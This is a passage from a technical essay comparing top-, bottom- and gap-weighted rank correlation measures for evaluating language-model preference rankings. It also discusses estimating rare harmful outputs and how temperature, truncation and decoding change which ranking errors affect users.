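| AP correlation | 0.50 | 0.875 | −1 | 4 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| NDCG | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.64 | 8.4 |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 32 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 0 | No bottom penalty |

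The last column removes the effect of scale, and it changes the picture. NDCG gives policy 1 an almost perfect score, yet it is more top-heavy here than AP correlation, which gives the same policy 0.50. A fall of 0.019 in NDCG is about 5% of the distance from a perfect list to a reversed one, whereas a fall of 0.5 in AP correlation is 25%. Nobody should compare a policy's NDCG with another policy's AP correlation, or read 0.98 as good without knowing what a bad ranking would score. (Random rankings don't score zero on RBO or NDCG either.)

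The rest of the difference comes from how quickly the weights fall. AP correlation's weights are proportional to $1/(i-1)$, so they fall from 1 for the top pair to 1/4 for the bottom pair. Weighted tau's weights fall a little more slowly because both members of a pair contribute to the weight. RBO's weight shrinks by a factor of $p$ at each step, and a swap deep in the list also affects a smaller share of the items down to that depth, so swapping the top pair lowers RBO $4/p^3$ times as much as swapping the bottom pair. For NDCG, the ratio also depends on the quality scores, but here the gap between A and B equals the gap between D and E, so only the discounts matter.

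### Which ranking supplies the weights

Every position-weighted measure needs positions, which can come from either of the two rankings. The choice makes no difference in the running example, because A and B occupy the first two places in both lists, but it matters a great deal when a response is ranked very differently in the two lists.

A policy that puts the worst response first and the others in the right order, E A B C D, misorders four pairs out of ten, for a tau of 0.2. Yilmaz and colleagues' AP correlation uses positions in the ranking under test and scores each response after the first by the fraction of responses above it that belong there. A has only E above it and scores 0 out of 1, B scores 1 out of 2, C 2 out of 3 and D 3 out of 4. The average is 0.479, and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives an AP correlation of −0.04.

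If the positions come from the reference ranking instead, B, C and D score full marks because every response that should be above them is. E should have four responses above it but has none, so it scores zero. The average is 3/4 and AP correlation is 0.50. The four misordered pairs are the same in both calculations, but here they all count as mistakes about the response in fifth place, where each misordered pair lowers the score least.

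The opposite error puts the best response last, B C D E A, and there the two values change places:

| Measure | Worst response first (E A B C D) | Best response last (B C D E A) |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AP correlation, positions from the policy ranking | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| AP correlation, positions from the reference ranking | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| AP correlation, average of the two | 0.23 | 0.23 |
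| Weighted tau, positions from the policy ranking | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Weighted tau, positions from the reference ranking | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NDCG | 0.76 | 0.90 |

"The top of the list" can mean the top of the policy ranking or the top of the reference ranking. Weighting errors by position in the policy ranking heavily penalizes promoting a bad response, while weighting them by position in the reference ranking heavily penalizes demoting a good one. The policy ranking therefore suits a developer who worries that the response the policy ranks first might be terrible. With reference positions, a policy that ranks E first gets the same 0.50 as policy 1, whose only error is ranking B above A.

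Taking positions from the reference ranking also has an advantage, because every policy is then scored with the same weights. If positions come from the policy's ranking, a pair's weight depends on where the policy put it, so two policies can get different credit for the same correct comparison. In AP correlation, for example, the pair of A and B carries a quarter of the weight when the policy ranks them first and second, but only an eighth when it ranks E above them and they fall to second and third.

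It isn't always clear which version a program computes. Yilmaz and colleagues define AP correlation with positions from the ranking under test, but Vigna seems to describe the same measure with positions from the reference ranking. Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, note that Shieh's weights come from a reference ranking. Running E A B C D through the program shows which version it computes, since one gives −0.04 and the other 0.50.

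Averaging the two directions, as Vigna does by default for weighted tau, avoids the choice, but the table shows a drawback. Any symmetric measure, meaning one whose value stays the same when the two rankings trade roles, must score E A B C D and B C D E A equally. This is because moving the first item of E A B C D to the end gives the true order, and moving the first item of the true order to the end gives B C D E A. RBO is symmetric by construction. A patent text, *Asymmetric rank-biased overlap*, objects that RBO weights both lists alike even though one is usually the reference, and proposes a version that doesn't.

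NDCG discounts each response by its position in the policy's ranking and takes its quality from the reference, so it gives a lower score to the policy that promotes E. Top-1 accuracy is 0 for both policies, even though a user who sees only the first response gets the second-best answer from one policy and the worst from the other.

*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes another symmetric option, rank-biased alignment, which gives each shared item a weight that depends on the average of its two positions. It penalizes small ranking errors much less than RBO does. If both measures use a parameter of 0.5 and assume full agreement beyond the visible lists, policy 1 scores 0.50 on RBO but 0.96 on rank-biased alignment, where A and B each keep most of their weight when they move by one place.

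Vigna's definition also allows the weights to come from any measure of importance outside the two rankings, even one that covers only some of the items. For language models, this could be a separate set of human ratings, which would keep the weights fixed even if the team replaced its judge model.

### Cut-offs and gradual weights

An older way to focus on the top is to ignore everything below a chosen depth. One measure that Yilmaz and colleagues discuss counts how many of the top $k$ items two lists have in common and divides by $k$. It can't detect ordering errors within the top $k$. With $k = 2$, policies 1 and 2 both get a perfect score, since each has A and B in the first two places. Ronald Fagin and colleagues extend Kendall's tau to top-$k$ lists, but their measure gives every pair within the top $k$ the same weight.

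A cut-off also makes the score change abruptly at an arbitrary rank. With $k = 3$, swapping the third and fourth responses lowers the score by a third, but swapping the fourth and fifth leaves it unchanged. RBO reduces this effect by taking a weighted average of the top-$k$ overlap over every $k$. As its parameter $p$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to $k = 1$, and RBO becomes top-1 accuracy.

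Henzgen and Hüllermeier treat the cut-off as one setting of a more general measure. The user sets a number from 0 to 1 for how much the difference between each pair of neighbouring positions matters, with 0 making the two positions a tie. For a list of five, the settings 1, 1, 0, 0 keep first and second place distinct and merge the last three. Policy 2's mistake then no longer counts, so it scores 1. Policy 1 has one misordered pair out of the seven that still count, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Settings between 0 and 1 can make errors count gradually less further down the list, instead of ignoring them past a cut-off.

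A sharp cut-off is right when the application has one. For example, if it shows users exactly three drafts, the order of the fourth and fifth is irrelevant. Most other cases call for weights that decrease gradually down the ranking, because the person running the test can rarely justify counting position ten but not position eleven.

### Lists that share only some items

Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that several weighted correlations, including AP correlation and Vigna's weighted tau, can only compare rankings that contain the same items. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest computing AP correlation on the common items alone, but this can hide most of the disagreement. For example, the lists A B C D E and A F B G C share A, B and C in the same order, so tau and AP correlation on those items are both 1.

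RBO counts the missing items as disagreement. At depths 1 to 5, the two lists share 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5 of their items. Under the usual assumption that agreement stays at 3/5 beyond depth 5, RBO at $p = 0.9$ is 0.63.

Corsi and Urbano note that researchers normally report this extrapolated score. Webber and colleagues also gave upper and lower bounds, which can be far apart for short lists. If two search engines return the same first five results in the same order, the formulas in Moffat and colleagues put RBO at $p = 0.9$ between 0.67 and 1, depending on the uncompared results below them. Yordanov warns that the extrapolated score can be quite inaccurate if agreement changes after the observed part of the lists, especially when that part is short and $p$ is close to 1.

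A fixed candidate set has none of these problems, since both rankings cover the same responses and agreement must reach 1 at the end. RBO's ability to compare lists containing different responses becomes useful when the lists come from the policies. For example, a researcher might compare the five responses a model is most likely to write before training with the five it is most likely to write afterwards. Many responses would appear in only one of the lists, and tau would ignore them.

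### Are the weights arbitrary?

The objection to all this is that someone has to decide how fast the weights fall, and nothing in the two rankings settles it. The decision matters most when policies make different numbers of mistakes. Compare policy 1 with one that puts the best response first and reverses all the others:

| Measure | B A C D E | A E D C B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | −0.20 | B A C D E |
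| AP correlation | 0.50 | 0.04 | B A C D E |
| Weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.16 | B A C D E |
| NDCG | 0.98 | 0.89 | B A C D E |
| RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.90 | 0.88 | B A C D E |
| RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.78 | A E D C B |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 | A E D C B |

For RBO the verdict changes at a $p$ of about 0.82.

Henzgen and Hüllermeier object that most earlier weighted measures lack formal properties that a measure of rank distance should have, such as satisfying the triangle inequality, and that many are tied to a single weighting scheme. Their own measure lets users choose the weights, which they have to state openly, but it doesn't help them decide which weights to use.

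Yilmaz and colleagues didn't want users to invent penalties, so they took the weights from average precision, a measure retrieval researchers already used and that has a simple meaning as a probability. An AP correlation of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen response is in the right order with a random one above it 75% of the time. But someone still has to choose the measure, and other search measures would have given other weights. Melucci (2009), in *Weighted Rank Correlation in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, similarly derived a family of weighted taus from gain, the idea that also underlies NDCG.

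NDCG adds another arbitrary element, the zero point of the quality scores. Adding 10 to the quality of all five responses doesn't change which are better or by how much, but it raises policy 1's NDCG from 0.981 to 0.992. This is a problem when the qualities come from a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between rewards. Two reward models that predict people's choices identically could therefore give the same policy different NDCG scores.

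Moffat (2022) defends measures like these against a related criticism, that their values aren't evenly spaced and need converting to an "intervalized" form. Moffat replies that a measure of search quality should represent how useful a ranking is to a user or a population of users, and that usefulness can have a true zero. On this view, the weights are a claim about users that can be right or wrong. The defence works for NDCG only if the quality scores measure usefulness on a scale with a true zero, and a raw reward model score doesn't.

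RBO's $p$ fits this reply best because it represents something measurable. If an application shows several drafts and logs how many each person reads, the average gives an estimate of $p$. An average of two drafts implies $p = 0.5$, which in the last table favours the policy that gets the first response right. An average of ten implies $p = 0.9$, and policy 1 comes out slightly ahead.

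## The case for weighting the worst responses or the size of the error

Top-weighted measures suit people who can stop once they have found something good. But a lawyer searching a company's files before a trial may need every relevant document, and the one that decides the case could be last on the list. Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, designed an evaluation method for searches like this.

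### The worst-off searcher

People who type the same query may need different things. One may have already read half of the relevant documents, and another may be able to use only one of them. Diaz and colleagues imagine one user for each non-empty subset of the $m$ relevant documents, or $2^m - 1$ users in all. They judge a ranking by how well it serves the worst-off of these users, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a decision should be judged by its value to the worst-off person.

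They prove that no user is worse off than one who can use only the lowest-ranked relevant document. The worst-case score therefore depends only on that document's position.

This score produces many ties. Search systems usually return only part of a collection, and Diaz and colleagues place any relevant document that a system missed at the bottom of its ranking, so systems that each missed something often get the same worst-case score. To break the ties, they borrow a rule called leximin from the economist Amartya Sen. Leximin compares the worst-off people under two arrangements, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on until there is a difference. Their method, lexicographic recall (or lexirecall), applies this rule to search results by comparing the positions of the last relevant documents, then the second-to-last, and so on up the ranking.

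Suppose one ranking has its three relevant documents in positions 1, 2 and 9, and another has them in positions 3, 7 and 8. Average precision is 0.78 for the first and 0.33 for the second, but lexirecall prefers the second because its last relevant document comes earlier. When two rankings have their last relevant document in the same position, lexirecall compares the relevant documents before it, so it would prefer the first ranking to one with relevant documents in positions 1, 3 and 9.

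Lexirecall can also be written as a weighted average of positions, with weights so bottom-heavy that the last relevant item in a list of 1,000 gets 99.9% of the total. Top-weighted measures are a poor substitute. When Diaz and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of random rankings, average precision and NDCG agreed with the worst-off user's preference only about 55% of the time. More differences between real systems were significant under lexirecall than under older recall measures, but only when the systems returned long lists. Lexirecall depends heavily on complete labels, because a relevant document that nobody has labelled might be the one the worst-off user needs.

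### From missing documents to harmful responses

Lexirecall penalises good documents in low positions. A developer who worries about harm can reverse the rule to penalise bad responses in high positions. The developer compares the highest-ranked harmful response in each list, prefers the list where it is lower, and goes on to the next harmful response if there is a tie.

If E is the only harmful response in the running example, policy 1 does better, because it ranks E fifth and policy 2 ranks E fourth. All the measures so far either gave the policies the same score or favoured policy 2. If D and E are both harmful, the policies tie, because both rank them in the last two places.

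Some methods emphasise the bottom less strongly. Reversing both lists before computing AP correlation gives policy 1 a score of 0.875 and policy 2 a score of 0.50. The measure by Henzgen and Hüllermeier can also emphasise the bottom, using settings of 0, 0, 1, 1 to merge the first three places and keep the last two distinct. Policy 1 then scores 1 and policy 2 scores 0.71. Other settings emphasise both ends of the list over the middle, which would suit a developer who cares about excellent and terrible answers but not about the order of mediocre ones.

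### Rare responses at scale

Preference training makes bad responses less likely, but it doesn't remove them. Even at the exact optimum, any response the starting policy could produce keeps some probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution, where testers almost never see them but a large group of users will.

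*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the model will produce one harmful response a day on average. A test of 1,000 queries would miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

They also measured how much ordinary tests miss. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training, to five models. First they took one greedy response per request, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 responses per request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful response, according to a judge model:

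| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with fewer samples per request, but less safe after 1,000. A small test can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as underestimate the danger.

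Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model, $q$, by adding a vector to its internal activations, draw $k$ responses from it, and correct for the change:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely as the original to write a harmful response, each appearance of that response counts as 1/200. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling with 500 samples would find no harmful responses 95% of the time.

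### Forecasting from a small test

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, the share of queries above some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad response when each query gets one response:

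$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of 10,000 independent queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

The riskiest queries in a deployment are usually riskier than any in the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for one of the three forms that the extremes of a distribution tend to take. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

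$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves whenever $n$ grows tenfold, so the line predicts $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. The test would have shown almost no sign of danger, yet a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the bad behaviour a tenth of the time.

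Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

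A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, whereas real attackers change their approach. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, one paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers could still predict the worst risk among unseen queries fairly well, but those queries were paraphrases of the same set of requests.

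### A harm rate or a rank coefficient?

These studies support paying attention to the low-quality tail, but they don't support doing it with a rank coefficient. They measure how likely bad responses are, and ranks discard that information. Suppose E is harmful and policies 1 and 2 can write only the five responses in the running example, with these probabilities:

| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
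|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| E (harmful) | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Policy 1 correctly ranks E last, so it scores better than policy 2 on every bottom-weighted measure. But it writes E 5% of the time, compared with 2% for policy 2. A developer who wants fewer harmful responses should choose policy 2, even though it misorders a pair at the bottom.

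A candidate set also contains only a few of the many ways to write a harmful answer. Training can make one text less likely but not its paraphrases. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is easy to compute but leaves out the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled responses and searched them for a keyword, which was closer to what they wanted to measure. Their forecasts remained fairly accurate there.

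Harm rates have weaknesses too. A policy that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero, so the rate should be paired with a measure of usefulness. It also depends on the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one response to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples of each, even for a perfectly safe model. Such errors can distort the percentages in the last column of their table much more than an average harm rate.

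Estimates of rare harms also need a rule for how much each kind of error matters. An estimate that is ten times too low might lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that is ten times too high might only waste effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that can be adjusted to set how heavily it penalizes each error. In one version, the penalty for estimating a true probability $q$ as $p$ is $q/p - \ln(q/p) - 1$, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. In the paper's experiments on very small models, a method with less bias usually did better when both errors were penalized about equally. A method that tended to overestimate could win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

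A harm rate is the better measure for a policy that people will sample from. A bottom-weighted coefficient makes more sense when a program uses the ranking to discard the worst of a fixed set of drafts. It can also be a quick check during training, because scoring fixed responses is much faster than sampling thousands of new ones.

### Weighting pairs by the quality gap

An alternative to weighting the top or the bottom is to weight each pair of responses by their difference in quality, since position may not indicate how much a mistake matters. Swapping the third and fourth responses may matter a lot if one is sound and the other is wrong, even when swapping two excellent answers would hardly matter. *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking* (Bhamidipati and Pal, 2009) extends Kendall's pair counting in this way, so that the spacing between scores counts as well as their order.

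Gao and Oard (2015), in *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient*, combined gap weights with the top weighting of AP correlation. Let $g_{ji}$ be the quality gap between the items at positions $j$ and $i$ of the ranking under test, and let $c_{ji}$ be 1 if they are in the right order and 0 if not. Their coefficient is

$$\tau_{GAP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{\sum_{j<i} c_{ji}\,g_{ji}}{\sum_{j<i} g_{ji}} - 1$$

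This formula adds up the gaps of the correctly ordered pairs at each position, whereas AP correlation counts the pairs. If all gaps are equal, the two coefficients are the same.

Suppose again that A to E have qualities of 10, 9, 5, 2 and 1. The next table gives the scores for each swap of neighbours, and its last column is tau with each pair weighted by its gap alone:

| Swapped pair | Quality gap | Kendall's tau | AP correlation | $\tau_{GAP}$ | Tau with gap weights only |
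|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (policy 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| D and E (policy 2) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With gap weights alone, policies 1 and 2 score equally again, and both mistakes are minor. The worst swap is B with C, because quality falls most between them. Gao and Oard's coefficient still penalises policy 1 most, and would do so even if A were only slightly better than B. Only one item ranks above second place, so the gap cancels out of the second-place term, which is 0 or 1 however large the gap is. This hardly matters in a ranking of 61 systems, but with five responses that term is a quarter of the average.

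Gao and Oard tested $\tau_{GAP}$ on the 61 systems in the fifth TREC. They swapped five random pairs of systems and repeated this 50 times, choosing either pairs whose scores differed significantly or pairs whose scores didn't. For significantly different pairs, $\tau_{GAP}$ averaged 0.65 and AP correlation 0.68. For the others, $\tau_{GAP}$ averaged 0.97 and AP correlation 0.92. $\tau_{GAP}$ therefore separated the two kinds of swap slightly more clearly than AP correlation did.

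$\tau_{GAP}$ ignores errors in the gaps between scores if they don't change the order. *Pearson Rank* (Gao, Bagdouri and Oard, 2016) describes a real case in which the best system was far ahead of the second, but the approximate scores put the two almost level. $\tau_{GAP}$ was still 0.91. The paper's replacement compares the gaps in both sets of scores even when no items have changed places, and it gives more weight to items with high reference scores.

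Weighting by the size of the error could be useful for checking a policy's implicit reward, since ideal training makes gaps in implicit reward equal to gaps in the training reward. It makes less sense for plain log-probabilities, where a gap may come from a difference in response length. The harm a swap does in use also depends on how much probability the policy moves from the better response to the worse one.

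### Weighting pairs by whether the difference is real

Some quality gaps may be noise. Kutlu and colleagues compared the systems in 11 TREC collections and found no significant difference for 22% to 37% of the system pairs.

Earlier researchers had dealt with this by dropping the doubtful pairs. Cormack and Lynam computed tau only on pairs that differed significantly in the true ranking. Kutlu and colleagues go further and also check for significance in the ranking under test. They give each pair a penalty $P_{ij}$ that depends on two settings, here called $a$ and $b$:

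| Order in the two rankings | Where the difference is significant | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both or neither | 0 |
| Same | One only | $a$ |
| Opposite | Neither | $b$ |
| Opposite | One only | $a + b$ |
| Opposite | Both | 2 |

With $N$ pairs in total, the coefficient and its top-weighted version are

$$\tau_{Sig} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}(1-P_{ij}), \qquad \tau_{SigH} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j<i}(1-P_{ij})$$

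Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ turns the first into Kendall's tau and the second into AP correlation.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Kutlu and colleagues tried to reproduce the official ranking of 30 systems from a 2014 web search track, using a sample of documents that both NIST assessors and crowd workers had labelled. The NIST labels should reproduce the ranking better, because it also came from NIST's assessors and the crowd sometimes disagreed with them.

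| Agreement with the official ranking | NIST labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.905 | 0.937 |
| AP correlation | 0.876 | 0.921 |
| $\tau_{GAP}$ | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| $\tau_{Sig}$ | 0.873 | 0.854 |
| $\tau_{SigH}$ | 0.810 | 0.790 |

Only the significance-aware measures gave the expected result, but the differences are small and come from one collection and one choice of settings ($a = 1$, $b = 0.5$). In another experiment, two rankings with a tau of 0.9 had a $\tau_{Sig}$ anywhere from 0.74 to 0.996, depending on the settings. Kutlu and colleagues leave recommended values to future work, so a researcher could get almost any score in that range by choosing the settings.

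Only half of this method transfers to policies. A search system's score is an average over topics, so it has a margin of error. A policy's log-probability for a given response has no sampling error, so there is nothing to test in the policy's ranking. Cormack and Lynam's version fits better because it requires significant differences only in the reference ranking. If raters can't reliably separate A from B but can separate every other pair, policy 1 scores 1 and policy 2 scores 0.78. If D and E are the doubtful pair instead, policy 1 scores 0.78 and policy 2 scores 1.

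Significance depends on the number of raters as well as the size of the gap. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a sample of 20 raters will probably not give a significant result, but a sample of 200 probably will. A pair can therefore start to count merely because the team collected more ratings.

### Can anyone measure the gaps?

Gao and Oard admit that their coefficient assumes a meaningful interval scale, where a difference of 0.2 matters twice as much as a difference of 0.1. They cite user studies in which some standard measures of search quality were very poor predictors of how well people completed their tasks.

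Gap weights from a reward model use only differences between rewards, so the arbitrary zero point that affects NDCG does not affect them. But a Bradley–Terry gap measures how consistently people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. The gap is 2.2 whether 90% of people prefer a tidy answer to an untidy one or 90% prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, though misordering the second pair could do far more harm.

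If harm is scored on the same scale as quality, the result depends on a number someone has to invent. In the running example, lowering E's quality from 1 to −100 turns gap weighting into bottom weighting. With gap weights alone, the two policies were equal before this change, but now policy 1 scores 0.996 and policy 2 scores 0.55. Gao and Oard's coefficient still scores policy 2 higher, by 0.58 to 0.50, because it has a fixed penalty for a mistake in the first two places. Reporting a separate harm rate avoids having to decide how many slightly better answers would make up for one dangerous answer. Gap weights are therefore safest when all the responses are acceptable.

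## Which ranking errors reach users under different sampling methods

A ranking error matters to users only if it changes what they read, so the same misordered pair can harm users of one application but not another, depending on how each gets its responses from the policy. Many applications sample at random, some look for the most probable response, and others draw several responses and return the one that a reward model scores highest.

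### Plain sampling

Suppose a policy can write only the five responses in the running example and has them in the right order:

| Response | Probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 10 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 |
| C | 0.15 | 5 |
| D | 0.10 | 2 |
| E | 0.05 | 1 |

Multiplying each quality by its probability and adding up gives the average quality that users get, 7.70. Now let responses $i$ and $j$ trade probabilities. Before the trade they add $p_iq_i + p_jq_j$ to the average, and afterwards they add $p_jq_i + p_iq_j$. The cost of the swap is the difference:

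$$(p_iq_i + p_jq_j) - (p_jq_i + p_iq_j) = (p_i - p_j)(q_i - q_j)$$

Swapping A and B, as policy 1 does, lowers expected quality by 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Swapping D and E, as policy 2 does, lowers it by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The first loss is twice the second, a smaller ratio than any of the top-weighted measures gives. Swapping B and C lowers expected quality by 0.60, six times as much as swapping A and B, because quality drops sharply between B and C. If E is harmful and has a quality of −100, swapping D and E lowers expected quality by 0.05 × 102 = 5.1, far more than the other swaps.

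The formula doesn't include position, so errors near the top lower expected quality more only if the policy's probabilities are further apart there. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.03 and the original qualities, swapping the top two responses would lower expected quality by 0.01, while swapping the bottom two would lower it by 0.07.

The same product of gaps also gives the average quality itself. If $\bar q$ is the plain average of the $n$ qualities, then

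$$\sum_i p_iq_i = \bar q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(p_i-p_j)(q_i-q_j)$$

In the example, $\bar q$ is 5.4 and the ten products add up to 11.5, so the average quality is 5.4 + 11.5/5 = 7.7. Plain sampling therefore has its own pairwise measure, similar to Kendall's tau but with each pair weighted by both gaps. The pair of A and E contributes 27% of the total, while A and B contribute less than 1%.

Rank measures can be badly misleading because they leave out the probability gaps. A nearly flat policy with probabilities of 0.21, 0.205, 0.20, 0.195 and 0.19, in perfect order, has a tau, AP correlation and top-1 accuracy of 1, but its average quality is 5.5, hardly better than picking a response at random. The peaked policy with A and B swapped has a tau of 0.8 and a top-1 accuracy of 0, but its average quality is 7.6. Changing the position weights cannot correct this, because the flat policy and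 the original peaked policy have the same ranking.

### The single most probable response

If the application always returns the most probable response, the comparison reverses. The flat policy returns A, with a quality of 10, and the peaked policy with its top two swapped returns B, with a quality of 9. Only the first-ranked response reaches users, so top-1 accuracy is the relevant rank measure, though the average quality of that response would also reflect how much quality each miss loses.

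Programs rarely find the most probable response. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which can miss that response. For example, one first word might have a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another first word has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first word and gets a response with a probability of 0.18, although the second would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that beam search would find the most probable response if it kept enough of them.

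But finding the most probable response may not be desirable. Zenn and Geiping cite earlier studies, some in machine translation, in which wider beams produced worse text and the most probable outputs were often repetitive. A candidate set of ordinary answers would not contain such text. A policy could therefore have perfect top-1 accuracy on the set and still return poor text when a search covers everything the policy could write.

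### Temperature

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each output's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature below 1 concentrates sampling on likely outputs, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

Applied to whole responses, temperature never changes their order, but it does change the cost of an error:

| Temperature | Top swap (A and B) | Bottom swap (D and E) | Bottom swap if E is harmful |
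|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 4.5 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.026 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Near 0 (most probable only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 2, the bottom swap is slightly worse than the top swap, even if no response is harmful. At 0.25, the top swap is worse, even if E is harmful. A top-weighted measure therefore suits low temperatures better, but a severe harm can still make the bottom swap worse unless the temperature is very low.

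In practice, programs apply temperature to one token at a time, which can reorder whole responses. For example, a response might start with either of two equally likely words, A and B. Word A has two possible continuations, each with a probability of 0.5. Word B has one continuation with a probability of 0.45 and ten more with 0.055 each. The most likely response starting with A has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The most likely one starting with B has a probability of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, so it ranks lower.

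A token-level temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them. The two equal continuations each stay at 0.5, while the continuation with ten unlikely alternatives rises from 0.45 to 0.87. The two responses now have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.435, so their order is reversed. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses would have preserved their order. Zenn and Geiping state that, in general, no token-level temperature reproduces whole-response sharpening unless the rescaling constants are the same after every possible beginning.

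### Truncation

Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Top-$p$ sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

If a program applies top-$p$ sampling to the five whole responses with a threshold of 0.8, it keeps A, B and C, so swapping D and E causes no loss. With a threshold of 0.9, it also keeps D. The swap then replaces D with E and causes a loss of 0.105, the same as the top swap and about twice the loss it causes in plain sampling. If E is harmful, the loss is 10.7. Truncation protects users from errors below the cut-off but increases the loss from errors that cross it.

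Real truncation, like temperature, works on tokens. A good response with one unusual word may become impossible, while a bad response made of ordinary words survives. The order of the surviving responses can also change, because the program divides each response's probability by the share of probability that it kept at every step:

$$\pi_{\text{trunc}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\prod_t k_t}$$

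Here $k_t$ is the share kept at step $t$. A response gains most if it passes through steps where truncation removed a lot.

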